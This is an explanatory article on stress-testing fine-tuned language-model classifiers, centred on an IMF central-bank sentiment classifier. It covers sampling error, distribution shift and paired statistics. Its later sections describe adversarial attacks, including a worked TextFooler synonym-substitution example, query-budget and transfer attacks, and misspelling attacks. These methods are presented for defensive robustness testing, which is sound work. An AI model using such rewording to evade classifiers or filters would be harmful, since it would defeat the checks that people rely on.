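# Testing fine-tuned text classifiers against adversarial rewording, sentence length and change over time in specialised corpora

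## What a fine-tuned classifier is and why one test score is not enough

A text classifier is a program that assigns each text one label from a fixed list, such as spam or not spam, a legal topic, or a diagnosis code for a hospital note. A common way to build one for a specialised field is to start with a pretrained language model, a neural network already trained on a very large amount of general text. The model is then trained further on a few hundred or a few thousand examples labelled by people in the field. This further training is called fine-tuning, and it produces a fine-tuned classifier.

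Fine-tuned classifiers are useful for studying central bank communication, for example. Central banks publish minutes, speeches and reports in careful, hedged prose, which investors read for signs of where interest rates will go next. A sentence that signals tighter monetary policy (usually higher rates) is hawkish, and one that signals easier policy is dovish. An economist can carefully label a few hundred such sentences, but labelling twenty million by hand is impractical.

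Researchers usually judge a classifier by one score, the share of correct labels it gives to texts not used in training. This score is useful, but it measures performance on texts like those in the test. It gives little information about how the classifier handles deliberately altered wording, much shorter or longer sentences, or text from another decade.

### From sentence to label

Silva, Moriya and Veyrune (2025), in *From Text to Quantified Insights*, a working paper of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), built a classifier of this kind for central banks worldwide. It labels each sentence by topic (one of 20, from inflation to climate change), communication stance (forward-looking or backward-looking), audience (one of five groups, such as the financial sector or the general public) and sentiment (hawkish, dovish, neutral, risk-highlighting or confidence-building). An extra class,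 metadata, covers captions, disclaimers and other sentences without economic content. They ran the classifier on 74,882 documents from 169 central banks, published between 1884 and 2025. The documents contain about 21 million sentences in more than 30 languages, and 87.4% of the sentences are in English.

One of those sentences comes from the European Central Bank's (ECB) decision of 12 December 2024: "The disinflation process is well on track." The classifier's output is inflation, forward-looking, financial sector, confidence-building. (A reader could make a case for dovish, since falling inflation makes room for lower rates. The distinctions are that fine.)

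The route from words to label has a few steps. Software first cuts the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a list of numbers for each. The encoder, which is the pretrained network, then recalculates each token's numbers again and again using all the other tokens to its left and right. That is how "tightening" can end up with different numbers in a sentence about interest rates and in one about bank regulation. From the tokens the encoder produces a single sentence vector, here a list of 1,024 numbers. A classification layer turns the vector into one raw score per label, and a formula called softmax turns the raw scores z into probabilities that add up to one:

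p(label k) = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K))

Invented scores of 2.0 for hawkish, 1.0 for neutral and 0.1 for dovish give probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The simplest decision rule picks the label with the highest probability, here hawkish. A user who prefers a missing label to a wrong one can add a threshold, say 0.7, and pass this sentence to a person because 0.66 falls below it.

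A fine-tuned classifier can give different labels to two sentences with the same meaning. Different wording produces different tokens, which lead to a different vector and different scores. When two labels have similar scores, a small shift is enough to change which one ranks higher.

Silva and colleagues trained two classifiers, one for topic and communication stance together and one for audience and sentiment together. A single classifier for all four would have needed examples of hundreds of label combinations, many rare or absent in real documents. They add up the probabilities of hawkish for each audience to get the probability of hawkish regardless of audience.

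### Fine-tuning on 840 sentences

The labelled set holds 1,200 sentences. A chatbot wrote 240 of them, which experts checked, three experts wrote another 240, and 720 came from real documents. The training set contained all 480 sentences written for the dataset and half of the real ones, 840 in total. The other 360 real sentences formed the held-out set. The sources were mixed because real documents contain too few examples of rare label combinations and expert labelling is expensive. As a result, central banks had published fewer than half of the training sentences.

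The starting model was bge-m3, a multilingual encoder whose developers trained it to give similar vectors to sentences of similar meaning in any language. Silva and colleagues fine-tuned it in two stages. The first is contrastive: training adjusts the encoder so that sentences with the same label move together and sentences with different labels move apart. Their loss function works on triplets, an anchor sentence a, a sentence p with the same label and a sentence n with a different one. In its usual form it is

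loss = max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m)

where d is the distance between two vectors and m a margin. The loss falls to zero once the sentence with the wrong label lies farther from the anchor than the one with the right label by at least m. The "hard" version that they used concentrates on triplets that the encoder still gets wrong or nearly wrong. Comparing sentences with each other stretches a small data set a long way, since 840 sentences make 352,380 pairs, although the pairs contain no more human judgement than the 840 labels did. In the second stage, training fits the classification layer on top of the vectors.

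### The scores, and a comparison from April 2025

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered held-out texts that a classifier labels correctly. It can be high even when the classifier does not distinguish between classes. Suppose 90 of 100 sentences are neutral and 10 are hawkish. A classifier that labels every sentence neutral has an accuracy of 0.90 but identifies none of the hawkish sentences.

The F1 score reveals this problem. For each class, precision is the share of the classifier's predictions of that class that are correct, and recall is the share of sentences in that class that it labels correctly. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR / (P + R). Macro F1 averages the class scores with equal weight, so the classifier that labels every sentence neutral gets 0.95 for neutral, zero for hawkish, and 0.47 overall.

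Silva and colleagues compared the fine-tuned classifier with GPT-4o on their held-out sentences. They gave GPT-4o, then a leading general-purpose model, the list of labels in a prompt.

| Label | Fine-tuned, accuracy | Fine-tuned, macro F1 | GPT-4o, accuracy | GPT-4o, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 0.689 | 0.650 | 0.731 | 0.551 |
| Communication stance | 0.924 | 0.917 | 0.828 | 0.570 |
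| Audience | 0.706 | 0.700 | 0.506 | 0.437 |
| Sentiment | 0.700 | 0.594 | 0.704 | 0.418 |

GPT-4o beat the fine-tuned classifier on topic accuracy and matched it on sentiment accuracy, but the classifier had the higher macro F1 on every label. Silva and colleagues attribute the macro F1 gaps to GPT-4o favouring common classes. Part of the gap may instead come from the prompt. On communication stance, GPT-4o trails by 10 points in accuracy but 35 in macro F1, which is odd for a label with two main values. The printed prompt lists only those two values, while the fine-tuned classifier has metadata as a third. If some held-out sentences are metadata, GPT-4o could not label them correctly, so its F1 for that class would be zero and its macro F1 could not exceed two thirds. Its score of 0.570 would then correspond to an average F1 of about 0.855 on the other two classes. The printed lists for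 audience and sentiment also omit metadata, so the macro F1 columns probably overstate the fine-tuned model's lead.

The comparison also dates from April 2025, and general models have improved a good deal since. Later evidence comes from other data sets. *Words That Unite The World* (Shah, Sukhani and colleagues, 2025) labelled 25,000 sentences from 25 central banks as hawkish, dovish, neutral or irrelevant. A fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an encoder from 2019, averaged an F1 of 0.740. GPT-4.1, prompted without labelled examples, averaged 0.586. The best general model tested, an open-weight Llama 3, averaged about 0.62.

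The gap is much smaller in *LabelFusion-TS* (Schlee, Lukassen and Weisser, 2026), which trained on sentences from the US Federal Reserve up to September 2015 and tested on 418 later ones. A fine-tuned RoBERTa-large reached a weighted F1 (each class counts in proportion to its frequency) of 66.1%, and the general model gemma4:31b, again without labelled examples, reached 64.1%. A two-point gap on 418 sentences is weak evidence of any difference, and RoBERTa-large was trained partly on labels that gemma4:31b supplied. The two studies use different test sentences, labels and comparison models, so they do not establish a trend.

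In *Decoding Central Bank Communication*, Hartwig, Schäfer and Jüngling (2025) compared a newer model, ChatGPT-5, with the older bag-of-words approach, which counts words and ignores their order. They used 201 documents from the Federal Reserve and the ECB. None of the three studies reruns the IMF test.

A small classifier has other advantages. Silva and colleagues estimated that running 21 million sentences through GPT-4o would cost about $20,000 at April 2025 prices, and they would have to pay again each time they changed the list of labels. Their own model also stays the same between runs, and they can share it. This stability matters for testing because results for a model may no longer hold once its provider changes it.

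The table leaves out calibration. A classifier is well calibrated if its probabilities match its success rate, so about 80% of sentences with a top probability near 0.8 should have the right label. Any probability threshold depends on calibration. Silva and colleagues report that more than half of all sentences get a probability above 0.6 for topic, above 0.7 for audience and sentiment, and of nearly 0.8 or more for communication stance. They take this as a sign of reliability, but it shows only that the probabilities are fairly high. Testing whether they are justified requires comparing them with correct labels, which the 360 held-out sentences would have allowed.

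### What 360 sentences can support

A score from a sample carries sampling error. For an accuracy p on n independently drawn sentences, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.70 and n = 360, this comes to 0.047, so an observed sentiment accuracy of 70% is compatible with a true value from about 65% to 75%. A later score of 67% on reworded sentences, or on sentences from the 1990s, is not by itself evidence of a decline.

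The margin of error is wider for single classes. The 360 sentences are spread over 20 topics and metadata, which leaves about 17 per class on average, and with 17 sentences a recall of 70% has a margin of roughly 22 points. The margin also assumes the sentences were drawn at random. Experts chose and labelled the real sentences in this set, and if they passed over unclear ones, accuracy on the full 21 million could lie outside the interval.

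The other weakness is that Silva and colleagues used the same 360 held-out sentences to choose the model and to score it. During the contrastive stage, they evaluated the model on these sentences every 500 steps and kept the version with the lowest loss. In the second stage, they selected the model by its accuracy on the same sentences. They did not train on the held-out set, but a model chosen for its results on a set tends to score higher on that set than on new data.

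If 20 candidate models each have a true accuracy of 70% and make their mistakes independently of one another, the best of them will score about 74.5% on average on 360 sentences, by luck alone. Real candidates from one training run share most of their mistakes, so luck probably inflates the best score by much less, but the bias is always upward.

The standard remedy is to add a third set, so that a validation set guides the choices and a test set stays unused until those choices are final. Shah and colleagues divided each bank's 1,000 sentences this way, with 700 for training, 150 for validation and 150 for testing. The IMF team correctly calls its 360 sentences a validation set. In *A Large-Scale LLM Analysis of Central Bank Communication*, a conference presentation of the same classifier, Gregarek, Silva and colleagues (2026) say the set lets the team iterate and see whether the model improves.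 That is a sensible use, but it makes the published figures somewhat optimistic, and there is no untouched test set to correct them.

### Failures that someone looks for, and failures that just happen

Better sampling would still leave the three changes untested: rewording that doesn't change the correct label, sentence length, and time. Sentences in that one ECB decision range from 7 words to more than 40, and a long sentence may contain both a hawkish clause and a dovish one.

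Average change and worst-case change call for different measures. In average change, texts differ from the test set without anyone trying to fool the classifier, so the useful measure is accuracy on the texts that actually turn up. In worst-case change, someone tries one wording after another until the label flips, so the useful measure is robust accuracy, the share of texts that keep the correct label under every allowed alteration. The two figures can differ greatly. Suppose each of 100 sentences has 20 acceptable rewordings, and the classifier labels 19 of them correctly and one incorrectly. Average accuracy is then 95%, but robust accuracy is zero because every sentence has a rewording that the classifier gets wrong, which someone can find by trying them all.

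Drift over the decades is an average-case problem, because officials writing in 1936 did not choose their words to mislead a classifier, and length is mostly an average-case problem too. Rewording can be average-case or worst-case, and users of the IMF classifier could plausibly search for wording that changes its label. According to Gregarek and colleagues, the IMF provides the classifier as a web application to member countries that receive advice on communication. A press officer could run a draft through it, dislike the result, change a phrase and try again. The tool has worked if the label changes because the message did, but if only the label changes, the officer has made an adversarial rewording without ill intent.

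One label can matter a good deal, because the IMF team condenses each policy decision into an index, (H − D) / (H + D), where H and D count its hawkish and dovish sentences. Silva and colleagues print the classifier's output for the ECB decision of December 2024, which has two hawkish sentences and four dovish ones, so the index is −0.33. If one hawkish sentence had been labelled neutral, the index would have been −0.60.

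### Three ways for the data to change

Texts from another period can differ from the training texts in ways that call for different tests. If x is a text and y is its correct label, the data a classifier is used on follow a joint distribution, P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x), where P(x) is how common the text is and P(y | x) is the probability that y is the correct label for that text.

In the first case, P(x) changes and the labelling rule stays the same. In a 2024 decision, the ECB announced the end of reinvestments under the PEPP, its pandemic bond-buying programme, and the classifier labels that sentence hawkish. No document from before the pandemic uses the acronym in that sense. But the rule that ending bond purchases tightens policy is older than the programme, so an economist from 2015 would agree with the label once told what the PEPP is.

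In the second case, the labels change in frequency. In *Central Bank Communication in Times of Uncertainty*, Caselli, Charry and colleagues (2026) found that European central banks in advanced economies moved towards forward-looking language over 2009–2025, while those in emerging markets moved towards backward-looking language. This kind of change distorts results even when the classifier recognises each label as well as before. Suppose, with invented rates, that it recognises 90% of forward-looking sentences and 70% of backward-looking ones. If the true forward-looking share rises from 50% to 80%, the measured share rises from 60% to 78%, so a 30-point increase is measured as 18 points. Accuracy rises from 80% to 86% because the easier label has become more common.

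The third case is a change in P(y | x), where the correct label for the same words changes. Schlee and colleagues give the example of a committee that "will act as appropriate". The phrase means further increases when rates are rising and further cuts when they are falling. A classifier that receives only the sentence must give it the same label both times, so it will be wrong at least once, however much training data it has had.

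The example is a convincing argument that a phrase can change its meaning over time, but it is weaker evidence that this has happened. Schlee and colleagues compare two real sentences, one labelled dovish from 2019 and one labelled neutral from 2000. The two share only the words "as appropriate", and the one from 2000 is about reporting ranges for money and debt growth. They also report that 66% of sentences were hawkish after the Federal Reserve's main rate had risen over the preceding six months, compared with 38% after it had fallen. But the share of hawkish sentences can change without any phrase changing its meaning.

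New vocabulary is visible in the texts, but a changed meaning shows up only when someone gives recent sentences new labels.

### What the IMF team has checked

The March 2026 presentation describes a larger corpus than the paper did, with more than 78,000 documents and over 25 million sentences from 171 central banks. The oldest text is from France in 1800. The presentation uses the same 1,200 labelled sentences, divided in the same way. Gregarek and colleagues now make a more modest claim about GPT-4o, calling the two models' performance comparable.

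Besides reporting held-out scores, Silva and colleagues compared the labels of some documents with those of their English translations, examined how high the probabilities were, and counted how often two labels competed for the same sentence. None of these checks involved rewording sentences within a language, and the published scores are not broken down by sentence length or year. The presentation adds no tests of rewording, sentence length or change over time.

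In *Discussant Remarks*, Thorsrud (2026) responded to the work at the same ECB conference. He asked whether classifying single sentences loses context that a paragraph would supply, and he wanted more evidence that one multilingual model does as well as models for single languages. Near the end, he listed another question among minor points to discuss at dinner: "What about semantic drift or changes in meaning over time?" That question deserves more weight when a classifier labels documents from 1800 and 2026 by the same rule.

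## Planning the tests: the claim, the sample and the measure

"This classifier is robust" is too vague to test. A testable claim specifies the texts, the allowed alterations, how they are chosen, the performance measure, and the largest drop users can accept. For the IMF classifier, the claim could be: "On English-language policy decisions published since 2015, replacing one or two words per sentence with randomly chosen synonyms that keep the correct label lowers sentiment accuracy by at most 3 percentage points."

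A result for that claim gives little evidence about how the classifier handles speeches, longer rewordings, or synonyms chosen because they fool it. The team should base the 3-point figure on what users do with the labels, and fix it before seeing any results, while nobody has a reason to stretch it.

The measured loss also has a margin of error, so the claim holds only if the whole confidence interval lies below the tolerance. Showing that a drop is "not statistically significant" is not enough, because almost any drop will be non-significant if the sample is small enough. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) applies the same rule to chatbots whose behaviour may shift after further training, and requires a finding of "no change" to state the largest change the test could have missed.

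### An index and a filter

The IMF team turns millions of sentence labels into indices. Nobody has a motive to fool the classifier about a 1995 annual report, and a wrong label on one sentence hardly matters if errors in the other direction balance it. A one-sided error, such as missing hawkish sentences more often than dovish ones, can ruin an index, because averaging over millions of labels removes random error but doesn't reduce this kind. A sensible claim to test is therefore that altering the sentences moves the index by no more than a set amount.

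Spam filtering is a worst-case problem because the sender needs only one wording that gets through. The claim should state the maximum share of spam that a sender can get past the filter within a given number of attempts. It should also state a limit on false alarms, because a filter could meet the first limit by blocking every message.

### Who could want a wrong label

For the filter, the claim has to describe the attacker. *JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one in a way that carries over well to other classifiers. The paper tests attacks on Jev, a commercial model that answers questions from a fixed set of options and gives probabilities. Web services often act on its answers automatically. The attacker may want any wrong answer, one particular wrong answer, or just low confidence, so that cases pile up with human reviewers. The attacker sees Jev's answers and probabilities,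 but not its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or training data. The attacker writes part of the text and, in a stronger variant, also edits the answer options. Each attack method is limited to between 64 and 1,024 queries per question.

An attack's success rate depends heavily on how many altered texts the attacker can try. In a sample of 465 pairs of question and attack method, the first altered text turned 13.1% of correct decisions into wrong ones, and the full search turned 43.2%. Feedback from Jev and the additional attempts both explain some of the increase, but the experiment does not separate their effects.

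Some attackers can also see the model's weights. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested fine-tuned classifiers against one attack that uses the weights to decide which words to try and two that do not. Hiding the weights, or even refusing all queries, gives limited protection, because an attacker can practise on another model. When Hu and colleagues sent the texts that had fooled Jev to eight other models, with no further search, between 34.0% and 51.7% of those models' correct decisions flipped. An attacker targeting the IMF classifier could practise on the model it was fine-tuned from, which anyone can download.

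The press officer who redrafts a text until the IMF's web application gives it the desired label fits the same description. Unlike a spammer, the officer has to publish a text that still states what the bank decided.

### Which alterations still cause trouble

A team can't test everything, so it helps to know where classifiers have failed before. The broadest survey of fine-tuned models, now dated, is *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 19 models with between 60 million and 13 billion parameters (weights) and ran them on out-of-domain tests, where the texts come from a different source than the training data, and on stress tests, which target suspected weaknesses.

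Some of the earlier problems no longer appeared. For 14 pairs of training and out-of-domain data, at least one model scored above 90% on its ordinary test and no more than 3 points lower on the out-of-domain test, a gap that Gupta and colleagues attributed to randomness. Film review classifiers also passed their stress tests.

Other problems persisted in the larger models. Among models that were at least 85% accurate on ordinary tests of whether one sentence follows from another, the best reached 49.6% on the hardest stress test. CheckList is a collection of very simple tests, including invariance tests, which change something irrelevant to the label and check that the prediction stays the same. Models that recognised duplicate questions with over 89% accuracy each scored above 95% on fewer than 45% of the CheckList tests. Larger models generally did better, but the gains levelled off, and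 on several tests a larger version did 10 points worse than a smaller one.

Later work also finds that larger models are not always more robust. Howe and colleagues attacked film-review classifiers by adding strings of tokens to the text. They succeeded almost every time against the smallest model in one family and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, though, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. In question answering, *RoParQ* (2025) reports that consistency across paraphrases generally rises with size, although fine-tuning made one smaller model as consistent as much larger ones. *MGSM-Pro* (2026), which varied the names and numbers in mathematics questions, found that newer models were more robust but found no clear relationship between robustness and size.

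Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, argue that researchers could worry less about robustness. They gave nine models 24 versions of each question, using paraphrases, stray characters and other light changes. Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in consistency, so models that were highly accurate on a task were mostly consistent on it too.

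This is good evidence about light, accidental changes, but a weak reason to skip testing a specialised classifier. Even on film reviews, where the models were 95–97% accurate, they gave the same answer to all 24 versions for only 81–94% of reviews. The IMF classifier is only 70% accurate on sentiment, so if the same trend holds, its answers should change often. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also did not test adversarial attacks, where the pattern may not hold. One model that Hu and colleagues attacked had the best score on a separate benchmark of harmless rewordings, but under attack it still got 45.5% of its previously correct decisions wrong.

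It is also worth reporting results for each kind of alteration separately, because a single average can hide differences between them. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, altered 100 mathematics problems in seven ways at increasing severity and found that the severity at which a model failed depended on the kind of alteration.

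### Choosing the measure

In an example with invented numbers, a classifier labels 1,000 sentences and then a reworded version of each. It labels 850 correctly before rewording and 800 after, because it gets 70 newly wrong and 20 newly right. It recognises 80 of the 100 hawkish sentences before rewording and 50 after, and it labels the 30 lost ones neutral. It predicts 100 hawkish and 100 dovish labels before rewording, and 70 hawkish and 100 dovish labels after.

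| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop in accuracy | 85.0% − 80.0% | 5.0 points |
| Relative drop in accuracy | 5.0 / 85.0 | 5.9% |
| Correct labels lost | 70 / 850 | 8.2% |
| Flip rate (all changed labels) | at least (70 + 20) / 1,000 | at least 9.0% |
| Loss of recall, hawkish | 80% − 50% | 30 points |
| Change in index, (H − D) / (H + D) | 0 / 200 before, −30 / 170 after | −0.18 |

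The flip rate is a minimum because a sentence can also move from one wrong label to another. It requires no correct labels, so a team can compute it on millions of sentences. But it counts improvements as well as damage. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports that paraphrasing cut the accuracy of two models by 6 to 10 points while also turning some wrong answers into right ones.

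Absolute drops in accuracy make weak classifiers look more robust than they are, because these classifiers have fewer correct labels to lose. Under the attacks of Hu and colleagues, Jev fell from 92.9% to 53.8% accuracy, and an open model called Von fell from 55.3% to 34.7%. Jev lost almost twice as many percentage points (39.1 against 20.6), but the losses were closer as a share of each model's original accuracy (42.1% against 37.3%).

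Accuracy and the index can move in opposite directions. If the rewording also caused the classifier to label as neutral 30 dovish sentences it had previously labelled correctly, accuracy would fall by another 3 points, but both counts would be 70 and the index would return to zero. The less accurate classifier would then be better for someone who uses only the index.

Tests of a filter should report misses and false alarms separately. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes a test set with 3,196 malicious requests and 100 harmless ones, on which a filter that blocks everything scores an F1 of 0.985. Tests should also measure what the service finally does. Hu and colleagues simulated a service that acts on Jev's answer when confidence is at least 0.8 and otherwise asks a person. Among questions that Jev had answered correctly and confidently before the attacks, the attacks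 sent 41.3% to a person and caused a wrong automatic action in 13.8%.

### The IMF translation check

The IMF team's own check of its classifier across languages shows how much depends on the measure. Silva and colleagues took 222 documents in Portuguese, French, Russian, Romanian, Spanish and Arabic, and had GPT-4o translate them into English. They ran the classifier on both versions and compared the shares of the labels in each document. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If p_k is the share of label k in the original, q_k its share in the translation and m_k the average of the two, then

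JSD = ½ Σ p_k log₂(p_k / m_k) + ½ Σ q_k log₂(q_k / m_k)

The result is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the two versions have no label in common. The averages for topic ranged from 0.07 for Spanish to about 0.16 for French and Arabic. For sentiment, the average was 0.15 for Russian and below 0.05 for the other languages. Silva and colleagues call these values remarkably low and conclude that the classifier is robust across languages.

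Label shares can stay the same while individual labels change. For example, if a hypothetical document has 20 hawkish, 20 dovish and 60 neutral sentences, and translation swaps the labels of 10 hawkish sentences and 10 dovish ones, the divergence is zero, although half the sentences that carry a policy signal now have the opposite label. The index doesn't change either, so the errors don't affect its users, but they do affect anyone who looks up what a bank said in a particular sentence.

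The values are also less reassuring than they look. With only two labels, a divergence of 0.16 is what results when one label's share goes from 27% to 73%. More generally, the divergence can never be larger than the smallest proportion of labels that must change to turn one set of shares into the other. An average of 0.16 for French topics therefore means that at least 16% of the labels in a typical document changed, if translation leaves the number of sentences the same. (Some software returns the square root of the divergence under nearly the same name. If the published averages are square roots, that minimum is only about 3%.)

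A better test would match each sentence with its translation, using the same translations, to measure the flip rate and show which labels turn into which. The translator, rather than the classifier, will cause some of those flips. Translating each document twice and comparing the two English versions would show how many flips come from the translator. Hu and colleagues did a similar check when they sent unchanged questions to Jev again and found only 0.17% of the answers wrong.

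### Comparing each sentence with itself

Matching also makes the statistics far more precise. In the invented example, accuracy fell by 5.0 points. With b sentences newly wrong, c newly right and n in total, the 95% margin for the drop is

1.96 × √( [ (b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)² ] / n )

For b = 70, c = 20 and n = 1,000, this gives 1.8 points. Treating the two scores as coming from unrelated sets of sentences gives 3.3 points, and an unpaired test would need about 3,300 sentences in each set to match the paired one. Miller (2024) explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that pairing is more precise because the same items tend to be easy or hard both times, so their difficulty cancels out of the difference.

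McNemar's test uses the same pairs to check whether there is a drop at all. It ignores the 910 sentences whose correctness did not change. If the rewording did no net harm, each of the other 90 would be as likely to become right as wrong, and about 45 would go each way. The test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = 50² / 90 = 27.8

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so a split of 70 to 20 is very strong evidence of a drop. With few changed sentences, it is better to calculate the probability exactly, as for coin tosses. For example, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 happens by chance about 11% of the time.

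McNemar's test does not show whether the drop is tolerable, but the interval does. It runs from 3.2 to 6.8 points, so a claim of "at most 3 points" fails. The test is also useless for an attack that targets only sentences the classifier already labels correctly, because such an attack cannot turn a wrong label into a right one. Texts from another decade have no matching originals, so comparisons over time usually have to use the wider unpaired margin.

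### Why 1,000 sentences can count as 345

These margins assume that the sentences are independent, but sentences from one document share an author, a subject and a style. A classifier that misreads one of them is more likely to misread the next. If a sample has m sentences from each document and the results of two sentences from the same document have a correlation of ρ, the effective sample size is

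n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 1,000 sentences, 20 per document and a correlation of 0.1 within documents, the effective sample size is 1,000 / 2.9, or about 345. If the changes in correctness cluster to the same degree, the paired margin grows from 1.8 to 3.1 points. The interval then runs from 1.9 to 8.1 points, so we can no longer tell from this sample whether the drop exceeds 3 points.

The effect can be larger in real data. Miller calculated standard errors for a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and allowing for the shared passages made them 3.05 times as large. The easiest remedy is to spread the sample across more documents, since 1,000 sentences taken five at a time from 200 documents would count as 714 independent sentences.

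Rewordings of the same sentence are also related to one another. Kaplan wrote six paraphrases of most questions and treated the question, not the paraphrase, as the independent unit.

Bootstrapping by document accounts for all of this without a formula. A program draws 50 documents at random, with replacement, from a sample of 50, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps every sentence and rewording of each document it draws and recalculates the drop. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The method works equally well for macro F1 or an index, but the interval tends to be too narrow with only a dozen documents.

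### Sample size, repeated tries and a locked test set

According to *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing models, many standard test sets are too small to detect the differences that papers report. The size needed depends on how many sentences switch between being classified correctly and incorrectly. If about 9% switch, detecting a true drop of 3 percentage points four times out of five takes about 780 independent sentences. With 20 sentences per document and the correlation above, it takes about 2,300. The IMF's 360 held-out sentences would not be enough.

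Rare classes need even larger samples. Estimating a recall of 70% to within 10 points takes about 81 sentences of the class, and if 5% of sentences are hawkish, a random sample needs about 1,600 sentences to include that many. A team can label extra sentences that the classifier classifies as hawkish, but it also needs to sample from the rest to find the hawkish sentences the classifier missed. It then needs to reweight the results to the true proportions before reporting overall accuracy.

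Testing 20 topics under three alterations means 60 comparisons. Even if the alterations have no effect, about three comparisons will look significant at the 5% level. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by 60. It is often better to name one main comparison in advance and use the others only to suggest further tests. Kaplan did something similar. After a first run over seven kinds of behaviour pointed to two, he wrote new questions for those two and reported only the results from those questions.

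Training also adds chance variation to the results. Fine-tuning usually starts from random values in the classification layer and takes the examples in random order, and a number called the seed fixes both. Different seeds can produce classifiers with similar clean accuracy but different weaknesses. Gupta and colleagues averaged over three seeds. Howe and colleagues used at least three and reported the median, lowest and highest results, which is more informative because an average can hide bad runs. A team comparing the robustness of two training methods needs several seeds for each, but a team that wants to know whether its current classifier is safe should test that classifier.

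The last step in the plan is to set the test sentences aside before any tuning begins. The data should be split by document, and where a bank repeats sentences from one statement to the next, every copy should go on the same side of the split. Thresholds, training settings and alterations should be chosen using other data. The IMF's 360 sentences have already been used to help choose the model, so testing its classifier properly would require newly labelled sentences.

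## Producing adversarial rewordings

An attack on a text classifier is a program that rewrites a text until the classifier gives it a different label. A team that attacks its own classifier can learn which wordings the classifier gets wrong before a spammer or a press officer finds them.

An attack has four parts. The goal defines success, for example any wrong label or one particular wrong label. The transformations are the possible edits, such as replacing a word with a synonym. The constraints rule out edits that change too much, for instance by capping the number of altered words. The search method determines which of the remaining versions to try, and in what order. TextAttack, an open-source library that several of the studies below use, lets users change each part separately.

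The transformations and constraints define the perturbation set, and the search determines how much of that set the attack explores. An attack can fail because no allowed wording fools the classifier or because the search missed one that does. Trying every wording is rarely possible. If eight words in a sentence can change and each has five substitutes, the sentence has 6⁸ possible wordings, or about 1.7 million.

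### TextFooler on one sentence

TextFooler (Jin et al., 2020) replaces words with synonyms one at a time. It needs the classifier's probabilities but not its weights. It is still a standard choice. For example, *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (Tuck and Verma, 2026) uses it as one of three attacks to test a detector of altered texts.

Take an invented sentence, "The Committee judges that elevated inflation warrants a restrictive policy stance." An invented classifier gives it a probability of 0.81 for hawkish, 0.13 for neutral and 0.06 for dovish. TextFooler first deletes each word in turn and measures how much the probability of the current label y falls:

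importance of word i = p(y | x) − p(y | x without word i)

If a deletion changes the label by itself, the formula also adds the rise in the new label's probability, but no deletion does so here. The attack skips stop words such as "the" and "that".

| Deleted word | Probability of hawkish | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| restrictive | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| elevated | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| warrants | 0.70 | 0.11 |
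| inflation | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| policy | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| stance | 0.79 | 0.02 |
| judges | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| Committee | 0.81 | 0.00 |

TextFooler then starts with the most important word and lists the words whose vectors are closest to its own, up to 50 in the original settings. It removes substitutes that are a different part of speech or that change the sentence too much. A separate model measures this change by turning the original and altered sentences into vectors and comparing them. The example uses a minimum similarity of 0.84.

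If any remaining substitute flips the label, TextFooler picks the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the substitute that most lowers the probability of the current label and moves on to the next word. Each replacement builds on the ones already kept. All the scores below are invented.

| Word | Substitute | Similarity | Hawkish | Neutral | Dovish | Result |
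|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| restrictive | restrictions | – | – | – | – | removed, a noun |
| restrictive | punitive | 0.78 | – | – | – | removed, too dissimilar |
| restrictive | tight | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.12 | 0.05 | not used |
| restrictive | stringent | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.07 | not used |
| restrictive | limiting | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.08 | kept |
| elevated | high | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.08 | not used |
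| elevated | heightened | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.09 | kept |
| warrants | merits | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.09 | flips the label, less similar |
| warrants | justifies | 0.87 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.10 | flips the label, kept |

The result is "The Committee judges that heightened inflation justifies a limiting policy stance", which the classifier labels neutral. An economist would probably still call it hawkish, though no central bank would write "a limiting policy stance". The attack used 16 queries: one for the original, eight for the deletions and seven for the substitutes that passed the filters. Real attacks need far more queries because their lists of substitutes are longer.

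The search is greedy, meaning that it never undoes an earlier change. Suppose that "limiting" and "justifies" would have been enough, with "elevated" left in place. TextFooler would miss this two-word change because it tries replacing "elevated" before "warrants".

The list of substitutes is the weakest part of the method on specialised text. "Restrictive" and "tightening" are technical terms in central banking, and word vectors trained on general English don't reliably distinguish the technical sense from the everyday one. A team can replace the automatic list with one approved by an economist, in which "elevated" can become "high" and "tightening" can become "raising rates". This produces fewer rewordings, but the failures they reveal are easier to interpret.

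### Misspellings, blanks and gradients

Other attacks change one or more of the four parts. Character-level attacks use typing errors instead of a synonym list. In *TCAB*, Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022) ran twelve attacks on three fine-tuned encoders, including BERT. A classifier labelled "the acting is amateurish" negative with a probability of 63.7%. After the DeepWordBug attack removed one letter, changing "amateurish" to "aateurish", the classifier labelled the sentence positive with a probability of 91.2%.

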